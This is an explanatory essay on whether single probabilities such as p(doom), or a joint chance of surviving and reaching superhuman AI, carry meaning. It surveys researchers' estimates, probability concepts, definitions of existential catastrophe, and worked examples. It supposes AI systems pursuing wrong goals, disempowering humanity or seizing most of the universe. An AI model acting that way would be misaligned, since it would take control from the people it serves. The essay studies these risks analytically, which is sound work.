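# Can one probability express humanity's chance of surviving and reaching superhuman capability?

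## The numbers people report and what they are meant to say

A headline probability is a single percentage offered as a summary of humanity's prospects. The best known is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or another permanent loss. AI researchers have shared such figures for years, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 one reached a mass audience.

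In a post on X dated 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, which involves making AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many OpenAI staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic staff understood them well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.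 Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He added that the company was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. He worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. His figure therefore concerns machines that did not exist when he wrote, and it depends on whether anyone builds them in time and on what they would then do.

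A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, posted a similar warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Marks wrote in a personal capacity and thinks researchers only have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints the three posts side by side. They agree in substance, but only Hubinger put a number on the risk, and the outcomes and time frames vary. Coxon wrote of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, Hubinger of the next ten years, and Marks of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years.

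### How the figures spread

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, pointed out that people had wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. He wondered why they had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that doom attracts attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of one half in his book *Our Final Century*.

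The most carefully qualified of the well-known figures comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. That total covers every source of risk, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He put the risk from AI that is not aligned with human values at one in ten, more than all the other sources combined. Ord concludes from the one-in-six figure that reducing the risk should be a major global priority, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

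*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, quotes Ord's warning that his estimates are neither completely objective nor precise, and that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Many risk estimates assume that people will make no more effort against a danger than they do today. Ord's estimates, including his figure of one in six, already allow for a serious response as the risks grow, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher without that allowance.

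The term p(doom) became widely used in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the dangers. That December, Fast Company quoted Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who said that strangers at two industry events had casually asked him for his p(doom). The magazine added that most people active in AI had by then offered a figure, even if they thought the question was stupid. The subject had a much larger audience in 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

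Public estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, range from 0% to nearly 100%. *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay against the use of p(doom), gives 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and roughly 95 to 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute devoted to the danger. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists others. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10 to 25%. Hinton has said 10 to 20%, which The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives as the chance of human extinction within three decades. These people are not all estimating the same event or the same period, which may explain part of the spread.

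People also mean different things by the numbers they give. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess based on gut feeling, and Scribner's article makes clear that he included himself. In 2024 he had put the risk above 50% based on his own impression of the arguments, but at 10 to 20% once he also took other people's opinions into account. Jan Leike, then a head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90%, which mostly rules out confidence in either direction. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, put his figure at 5% on good days and as high as 50% on bad ones, according to Fast Company.

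Some of the people most worried about AI do not ask others to trust their exact figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that people's p(doom) figures may be far from accurate, but urges readers to treat them as reports of a real emergency from experts across the field. Some critics see giving a number as a social signal that the speaker belongs to the circle of people who have thought about AI risk.

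### Survival together with a milestone

Another kind of headline number gives the chance of a hopeful outcome, in which humanity survives and also reaches a superhuman threshold. The threshold is a stated level of capability beyond the human one, such as AI that outperforms people at every task. A p(doom) of 10% does not imply a 90% chance of this outcome, because the world can also survive without reaching the threshold.

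Ord started from a rough expert view that AI systems have a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Suppose that such a catastrophe can happen only if these systems appear, and ignore all other hazards. The chance of getting such AI without a catastrophe is then 40%. On these assumptions, humanity's chance of survival is 90%, because it also includes the 50% chance that nobody builds such AI this century. Someone who saw only the 40% might wrongly conclude that humanity's odds of survival were worse than even.

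### The vocabulary of probability

The arguments over these figures rely on a handful of terms from probability theory. All of them have ordinary uses.

Every p(doom) is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a meeting will be a waste of time. The number reflects how confident they are, given what they know about the agenda and who is coming, rather than a record of past meetings.

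A conditional probability, written P(A given B), is the probability of A if B happens. For example, a traveller taking a train to the airport may have a small overall chance of missing the flight, but if the train is late, that chance might be one in two. In that case, P(missed flight given late train) = 0.5.

A joint probability is the probability that two things both happen. To find it, multiply the chance of one by the conditional chance of the other:

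P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B)

If a train is late one day in five, and a late train makes you miss your flight half the time, the chance of both happening is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, so each requirement added to a prediction lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

Hubinger's figure has this structure when read with his second post. If a reader shares his worry, thinks that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, and gives an even chance that one will exist within ten years, then a total above 10% implies a chance above 20% that everyone dies if one is built. A reader who thinks superintelligence is nearly certain within the decade needs to put that second chance only a little over 10% to reach the same total, so the two would report the same number but disagree about how dangerous a superintelligence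 would be.

Bengio has partly explained his July 2023 figure of about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second input is conditional on the first, their product is above 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total.

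Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over a long record, so one wet day after a 30% forecast doesn't count against her.

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate the probability of a new case. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular 19-year-old will crash this year might look at 19-year-old drivers, drivers of the same model of car, or drivers in the same town. The driver belongs to all three groups, and their crash rates may differ, so the insurer has to choose one or find a way to combine them.

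### Five questions in "is it meaningful?"

People who argue over whether a headline probability is meaningful are often answering different questions. There are at least five such questions, and a figure can do well on one and badly on another.

Reported probabilities differ in how well they define the event. An event is usually considered well defined if two honest observers, looking back, would agree on whether it had happened. "AI kills all humans by September 2036" comes close to meeting that test. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" fails it, because people could live through the same decade and disagree about how badly it went. The definition also has to include what the speaker assumes people will do about the risk. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the usual figure is not conditioned on any response,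 though the danger might be much lower under effective global regulation. Ord's estimate allows for a serious response, but most people who give a number in conversation don't say what response they assume.

A person's credences are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Someone who gives 10% to human extinction through AI by 2036 cannot consistently give 5% to human extinction from any cause by 2036, because the second event includes the first. Checking for coherence can reveal mistakes, but it does not show which probability is correct. The Cosmos Institute points out that a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% can each belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

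A person can be coherent and still ignore the world, so response to evidence needs separate treatment. An observer needs to find out what the person could learn that would change the number, in which direction and by how much. Ord remarked that a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 was not so far from his own view, since it would not take all that much evidence to shift someone from one figure to the other. Under the rules of probability, going from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is eleven times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A change in the number proves little by itself, however. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his figure from 20% to above 80% in 2023, and an observer would need his reasons to know whether he was responding to evidence. The differences between Shear's figures on good and bad days seem to reflect his mood more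 than evidence.

A p(doom) is also hard to check. The Cosmos Institute contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, and the next year's deaths could reveal an error. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of extinction had also given survival a 70% chance, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Even a person who conscientiously revises their p(doom) with every new finding might therefore hold a figure that no later event could show to be wrong.

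How useful an estimate is depends on the decision it informs. Ord thought that one in 100 and one in ten might not be far apart in practice, because a risk of either size would deserve to be a key global priority. Other decisions need a more precise estimate. A patient who knows only that a lump has between a 1% and a 10% chance of being fatal has reason enough to see a doctor. But if the only treatment is an operation that kills 3% of patients, that range is too wide to decide whether to have it.

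## What counts as survival, catastrophe and a superhuman threshold

A single survivor in September 2036 would be enough to show that AI had not killed all humans. Most of the other outcomes that people call doom are harder to recognise, because they leave survivors, who may be poor, powerless or quite content. Definitions of doom differ over which of these outcomes count, so switching definitions may multiply a person's probability of doom by four or more, even if they haven't changed their mind about what will happen.

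### Deaths, extinction and lost potential

Changes in population are the easiest outcomes to define. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines a catastrophe in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. That is about 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Near extinction requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years, which could still leave about 400 million people, roughly the world's population in the late Middle Ages.

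Literal extinction requires the death of every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. If everyone became infertile in 2035, the last people might live into the next century, and a forecast of extinction by 2036 would be wrong.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks the word "extinction" needs further qualification. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so she counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. In her view, it also wouldn't matter in itself if our descendants evolved into another species or moved to other planets. Her refined definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, where "sentient" means able to feel.

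Most of the field uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes both extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. It sorts these catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as it could feasibly achieve. In human extinction, people die out before they reach maturity. In permanent stagnation, they survive but never reach it, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realization, they reach maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects and then permanently lose them.

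Two of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe therefore begin after humanity has passed a very high threshold of capability. Someone who reports the chance that humanity "survives and becomes superhuman" may be counting some of these catastrophes as successes.

Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, and it can happen while people remain healthy. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing over one decision after another because machines decide better or faster. Each step may be reasonable. The loss becomes existential only when people can no longer take the decisions back, so even deep dependence does not count if people could still reverse it.

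The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest able to rebuild. A lasting tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, yet it might take over with little or no bloodshed or economic damage, as *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes.

"Permanent" is the most troublesome word in all these definitions. One forecasting study, which tried to make it exact, defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Jhrosenberg explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that an unrecoverable collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years. This is precise, but nobody could wait long enough to see whether such a collapse had happened. The definition also leaves out disempowerment,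 since a rich and numerous population with no say over its future would stay above both thresholds.

### How much has to be lost?

"Potential" is almost as hard to define as "permanent". If it means the best future still open to humanity, then it can remain undiminished after what looks like a clear existential catastrophe. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so under this definition the takeover has not reduced humanity's potential at all.

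She prefers to measure expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future has a value of 60, the dictatorship 1 and immediate extinction 0. If people were sure of a free future beforehand, the takeover cuts expected value from 60 to about 1.6, a loss of 97%.

In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe for Greaves if

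E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. α (alpha) is the fraction of the future's value that must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague.

The word "if" in the formula is ambiguous, as Greaves shows with another example of a dictatorship. This one is permanent from the start, but only its inner circle knows this until the public finds out years later. Under ordinary conditional probabilities, the discovery itself would be an existential catastrophe, because it lowers everyone's expectations so much. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal, and on that reading the catastrophe happened at the takeover. A catastrophe might therefore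 occur before a forecast's deadline without anyone outside the regime knowing.

If speakers apply Greaves's definition with their own credences, a more pessimistic person can also report a lower probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that a free future is worth 100, disempowerment 5 and extinction 0, and neither expects extinction. The optimist gives disempowerment a 20% chance, so her expected value is 81. Disempowerment would reduce it to 5, a loss of 94%, so she reports a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. The pessimist gives disempowerment a 98% chance, so his expected value is already only 6.9. Disempowerment would reduce it by just 28%, too little to qualify, so he could report a chance near zero even though he thinks disempowerment is almost certain. Greaves avoids much of this problem by using the probabilities that the evidence supports, which need not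 match anyone's actual credences, but people who exchange p(doom) figures have only their own credences to use.

The formula also contains a moral assumption, because it uses the badness of extinction as its yardstick. Greaves acknowledges that some ethical views do not treat extinction as enormously bad. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, or who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness, may need a different yardstick.

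### Four hard cases

In the first case, AI systems take over the reachable universe but leave people the Solar System. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, says many people would not call this doom, though humanity would have lost some 4 billion galaxies. The outcome meets Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. The post concludes that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90 to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. One commenter objected that Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include the AI systems themselves. The commenter argued that they might do something wonderful with the galaxies, and that sparing the Solar System would suggest their values were not wholly alien. If they filled the universe with paperclips instead, the commenter expected most people to call it doom.

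Another commenter found it strange that a future could keep 1% of its potential, be better than anything in history, and still count as a catastrophe. He proposed counting only losses above 99.999%. Many good futures would then no longer count as catastrophes, but the single-star future probably still would, since one star is far less than 0.001% of 4 billion galaxies.

Nathan Barnard argues in *Taboo P(doom)* that one word should not cover both the death of everyone and a future in which people stay on Earth and live long, comfortable lives while machines make every important decision. Two people might report the same p(doom) even though one fears that AI will take humans apart for their atoms and the other fears a slow loss of control in which nobody dies. Barnard thinks that preventing these outcomes may require different measures. He adds that losing 99.99% of the future's value is a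 disaster mainly by the standards of total utilitarians, who judge a future by the sum of all the happiness in it. Someone who sees no great harm in happy people never existing could reasonably worry more about a permanent tyranny.

People who want a lasting ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, see it as survival. If the ban is permanent, and technological maturity is impossible without superintelligence, it counts as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme. Its status is less clear when judged by expected value. Suppose a future with superintelligence is worth 100 but building it carries a 40% risk of extinction, so the expected value is 60. A permanent ban that leaves a future worth 20 cuts that by two thirds. But if there is an even chance that a later generation will lift the ban once it can build such systems safely, the expected value is 60 again.

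Why the world lacks superintelligence may also matter. Greaves thinks it natural to treat the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not the fact that nobody ever founds one. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence is an event that could be a catastrophe, but if people just never build it, there is no event to count as one.

In the last case, non-biological descendants, such as conscious machines, gradually replace people. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. She thinks the same could be true of successors that feel nothing, if they create many other beings whose lives go well. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* also distinguished replacement by mindless machines from replacement by machines that matter morally, and Barnard agreed, provided the machines were conscious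 and living good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential, but only because they assume it would end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who counts successors as a continuation of humanity would have to revise this classification.

The table below assumes that nobody dies violently in any of the four cases.

| Case | Are humans extinct? | Has the population fallen 10% in five years? | Have humans lost control for good? | Is it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
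|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep the Solar System and AI takes the rest | No | No | Yes, beyond the Solar System | Yes, unless the AI puts the rest to desirable use |
| Comfortable lives without control | No | No | Yes | Depends on what "desirable" development requires |
| Lasting ban on superintelligence | No | No | No | Yes, if it is permanent and blocks technological maturity |
| Descendants who are not biological | Yes | Only if the change is fast | Depends on whether the descendants count as "us" | No, if they flourish |

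### Thresholds from an exam to technological maturity

Superhuman thresholds vary as much as definitions of doom. One of the most demanding is high-level machine intelligence, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A single task that people still did better or more cheaply would keep the world below this threshold. Ord's threshold, AI that outperforms humans at almost every task, allows a few exceptions.

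The blogger Scott Alexander uses a lower threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most mental work. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Such an AI need not be superhuman at anything, and it might be no good at physical work such as plumbing.

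Other thresholds depend on how AI affects the world. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, notes that AI could be transformative by complementing people at some tasks, without surpassing them at every task. The tournament's definition of "advanced AI" was stricter than one Metaculus question's definition of AGI and looser than another's.

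Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets a higher threshold, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An AI that was slightly better than people at every task would qualify as high-level machine intelligence but not as superintelligence, and nobody has specified how much better "greatly" means. Technological maturity is a still higher threshold, and it applies to a whole civilisation. To know that they had reached it, people would need to know roughly how much technology is possible, and they may not learn that until very late.

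The other extreme is a threshold that two honest observers could agree on. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a Metaculus question, describes an exam in which one machine competes with three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking all four candidates the same questions, chosen to favour the humans. The candidates may use the internet but may not consult another person. A disinterested judge marks the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the machine passes if it beats at least two of the students.

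By late 2025, about 2,800 forecasters had put the chance of a machine passing the exam before 2040 at 96%. The exam is hard for people, and one physics graduate from a top university said in an online discussion that he was not at all confident of passing it. But it tests only two hours of answering questions, so a machine could pass without being able to run a laboratory or a company, let alone transform a civilisation.

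The choice of threshold can determine the size of a headline probability. Requiring a pass in this exam, at 96%, as well as survival would barely lower someone's figure, whereas requiring technological maturity could reduce it to almost nothing. Both figures might be called humanity's chance of surviving and becoming superhuman.

### Cause, deadline and condition

Even a well-defined outcome leaves three things unspecified, one of which is the cause. Some people include nuclear war and engineered pandemics in their p(doom), while others count only AI. "Caused by AI" is itself unclear. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish among AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, people who misuse obedient systems, and companies or governments that deploy AI carelessly or under competitive pressure. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, forecasters might disagree about whether to blame AI or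 the terrorists.

A reader could quote 30%, 11% or 3% as the Metaculus crowd's probability of doom, depending on the cause and severity they count. At one point, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. They gave a 37% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred, which implies an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe. They also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more, which implies about a 3% chance of near extinction through AI. These forecasts change over time. At another point, the chance that AI would be responsible was 25%, which would make the last figure a little over 2%.

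The deadline can matter just as much. To compare figures for different periods, the simplest method is to assume a constant yearly risk, h. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of a catastrophe within N years is

1 − (1 − h)^N

Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.18%. A 10% risk per decade corresponds to about 1.05% a year, or about 55% over 75 years. The total is less than 75% (7.5 × 10%) because each decade's risk applies only if people have survived the earlier decades.

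| Stated risk | Per year | Over 10 years | Over 75 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 per century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 13% | 17% |
| 10% per century | 0.11% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 10% per decade | 1.05% | 10% | 55% | 65% |

Ord put the risk from AI at 10% over the century, and Hubinger put it at more than 10% over the decade. Assuming a constant rate, Hubinger's annual risk is at least ten times Ord's. Hubinger counted only the death of all humans, while Ord counted a wider class of catastrophes, so the gap for extinction alone would be even larger.

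A constant rate of risk suits asteroids better than AI. If the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence, most of the risk may fall within a few years of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years should give the same 10% over 75 years if they are sure that superintelligence will arrive this decade and that humanity will be safe if it survives the arrival. Someone who expects increasingly dangerous systems every decade might go well above the 55% that a constant rate implies over 75 years. Converting a figure for one period into a figure for another therefore requires some view of when the danger comes.

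Without a deadline, any constant risk eventually adds up to near certainty. Even at Ord's rate, the cumulative risk would reach 84% after a thousand years. Since humanity must die out some day, the probability that AI will ever kill everyone depends partly on how likely something else is to do so first.

The remaining blank is the condition. Some people give the chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence, and others, like Hubinger, give an overall chance that allows for nobody building it. Conditions can also hide part of the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into outcomes that come through a worldwide catastrophe and outcomes that come without one:

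P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and no C)

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of then leading to an existential outcome, it contributes 3 percentage points to the total existential risk. This figure omits slow disempowerment, which can happen without a catastrophe. If that has a further 15% chance, the total is 18%.

### When an ambiguous figure still informs

Isaac King wants those worried about AI to stop using the term p(doom), largely because he thinks people confuse its different meanings. He lists the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after AGI if someone builds it, and the same chance for superintelligence. He says there are about ten more meanings, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future.

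King complains that these probabilities may differ wildly and that people can't find out what they disagree about. One person may give a low figure because he doubts that today's kind of AI can lead to AGI. Another may expect AGI soon but doubt that it would quickly become superintelligence, and a third may think superintelligence will be easy to align. Evidence that changed one person's mind might not sway the others.

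A commenter on King's post imagined two people who define "doom" differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90% because she thinks humanity will very probably lose control, though she doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. Bob expects the same future but takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he says 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humans will stay in charge, when he gives disempowerment a 95% chance and accepts it for the sake of progress. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether progress justifies disempowerment.

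Defenders of the term reply that ordinary language is no better. One LessWrong commenter argued in a later discussion that 50% is alarming even though two people may mean different things by it, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague. The commenter's opponent answered that vagueness does little harm when everyone notices it. People know they have learned little from "I'm worried", but a percentage sounds clear, so they don't think to ask what it refers to.

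The defenders are right about high figures, within limits. Of the usual meanings of "doom", extinction is the narrowest and existential catastrophe is one of the widest. So for the same cause, deadline and condition, the chance of extinction can't be higher than the chance of existential catastrophe. If someone gives a 50% chance of doom and means either of these or something in between, a listener can conclude that they put existential catastrophe at 50% or more, which is alarming whichever meaning they intended.

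If someone puts the chance of doom at 5% without defining doom, the listener learns only that the speaker puts extinction at 5% or less. The speaker might, like Bob, still consider disempowerment almost certain. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* recommends that people give a separate probability for permanent disempowerment. It adds that a very high figure for extinction, or a very low one for existential catastrophe, is clear on its own, because either leaves little probability for permanent disempowerment without extinction.

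A high probability can mislead a listener who mistakes the condition attached to it. If someone says "50%" but means "if we build superintelligence", and doubts that we will, their overall estimate may be less than 1%. The deadline matters less for people who expect superintelligence soon and think it would quickly either kill everyone or prove safe, because they place almost all of the risk in the same few years.

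King's objection holds whenever people compare figures. A reader can tell whether Hubinger is more worried than Ord, or whether one researcher has become more worried since last year, only if both figures use the same outcome, cause, deadline and condition. An undefined 50% is often sufficient for a listener who only wants to know whether the speaker is seriously worried.

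## What is lost when survival and a milestone share one number

Two people can agree on the outcome, the deadline and the threshold, report the same probability, and still disagree about how much danger humanity is in. This can happen when they report a joint probability, such as a 54% chance that humanity survives the century and builds superhuman AI. The other 46% includes both extinction and survival without such AI, and a reader can't tell how much belongs to each.

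### Four outcomes behind one percentage

Suppose that survival means humanity is not extinct in 2100, and that the threshold is AI that outperforms people at every task. Humanity may or may not survive, and somebody may or may not build such AI by then, which makes four possible outcomes. The joint headline gives the chance of only one of them:

P(survive and reach) = P(reach) × P(survive given reach)

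Anna is nearly sure that superhuman AI is coming and thinks it will be very dangerous, so she puts P(reach) at 0.9 and P(survive given reach) at 0.6. Ben is less sure that it will come this century but expects it to be fairly safe, so he puts P(reach) at 0.6 and P(survive given reach) at 0.9. Both multiply their numbers and report a 54% chance that humanity reaches superhuman AI and survives. They also agree that if nobody builds it, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, with the other 5% covering wars, pandemics and other hazards.

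| Outcome by 2100 | Anna | Ben | Anna, after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached, humanity survives | 54% | 54% | 6% |
| Threshold reached, humanity extinct | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| Threshold not reached, humanity survives | 9.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Threshold not reached, humanity extinct | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| **Total chance of survival** | **63.5%** | **92%** | **91.5%** |

Anna puts the total risk of extinction at 36.5% and Ben puts it at 8%. Someone who heard just "54%" could work out only that the speaker's estimate of that risk was between 0 and 46%.

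The last column shows what happens if governments ban superhuman AI and the ban cuts Anna's P(reach) to 0.1. Her joint figure falls from 54% to 6%, while her estimate of humanity's chance of survival rises from 63.5% to 91.5%. Anyone who ranked policies by the joint figure would reject the ban, even though it removes more than three quarters of the risk of extinction. They would also favour an all-out race that made superhuman AI certain, because it would raise Anna's joint figure to 60%, even though it would lower her estimate of survival to 60%.

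The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Write r for P(reach), s for P(survive given reach) and t for P(survive given that nobody reaches the threshold). Then

P(survive and reach) = r × s

P(survive) = r × s + (1 − r) × t

If r rises by one percentage point, the joint probability rises by s points, which is a gain unless s is zero. The chance of survival changes by s − t points, which is a loss if people are more likely to survive without reaching the threshold. For anyone who thinks they are, a policy that only changes the likelihood of superhuman AI improves one measure and worsens the other.

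The same ban would cut Ben's joint figure from 54% to 9%, nearly as large a fall as Anna's. But his chance of survival would rise by only 2.5 points, compared with 28 for Anna. The joint figure is a better guide when a policy makes the technology safer. If research raised Anna's P(survive given reach) from 0.6 to 0.7, her joint figure would rise to 63% and her chance of survival to 72.5%.

A real ban might also change the conditional probabilities. It could give researchers time to make AI safer, or it could drive development into secret laboratories where nobody takes precautions. The 95% chance of survival without superhuman AI is also open to dispute. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity would still face other existential risks if it gave up superintelligence, and these seem likely to grow as other powerful technologies appear. If Anna put t at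 0.5 instead of 0.95, the ban would reduce her chance of survival from 59% to 51%. Whether the ban helps therefore depends on t, which isn't used to calculate the joint figure.

An ordinary p(doom) has a related problem, because it groups together all outcomes other than doom. A reader commenting on an article by Hanania argued that much of the probability of avoiding extinction comes from worlds in which AI never becomes superhuman. The reader thought that an AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more capable of killing us, so a low p(doom) is a poor reason to gamble on the benefits. Another reader suggested that some optimistic forecasts already account for the possibility that governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, someone reassured by a low figure might oppose the restrictions that the forecaster was counting on.

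### Surviving until the threshold, or after it

"Humanity survives and reaches the threshold" can mean that people last long enough to reach it, or that they are still alive some time afterwards. On the first reading, "survives" adds nothing, because only living people can build superhuman AI. The probability is then P(reach), which is 90% for Anna and 60% for Ben. This makes Anna seem more optimistic than Ben, although she thinks extinction is more than four times as likely as he does.

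Cannon (2025), in *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, asks users to enter the fraction of human-like civilisations that survive long enough to reach a superhuman level of technology. He uses "DOOM" for a person's credence that our world will never become superhuman. A peaceful world that lasted a million years without becoming superhuman would therefore count as doom, while one that became superhuman and destroyed itself a week later would not. Because the definition refers to the world and not to its human inhabitants, it is less clear how to classify a world in which people die and their machines later become superhuman.

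The risks in the two readings also build up differently over time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* between state risks, which last as long as humanity remains in a condition, and step risks, which come from passing through a change. Bostrom compares the choice between them to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day that adds up over time, while an operation concentrates a much larger risk into a single day.

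A deadline of 2100 leaves out how the risks compare over a longer period. Anna and Ben's 5% risk without superhuman AI is a state risk of about 0.07% a year until 2100. If that rate continued, humanity's chance of surviving without the technology would fall to 60%, Anna's estimate of the chance of surviving its arrival, after about 750 years. It would fall to Ben's estimate of 90% after about 150 years. If superhuman AI would end all other hazards, a permanent ban would eventually make extinction more likely by both estimates, but about 600 years sooner by Ben's.

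### What experts answer when the questions are separate

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has separate questions about thresholds and catastrophes. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

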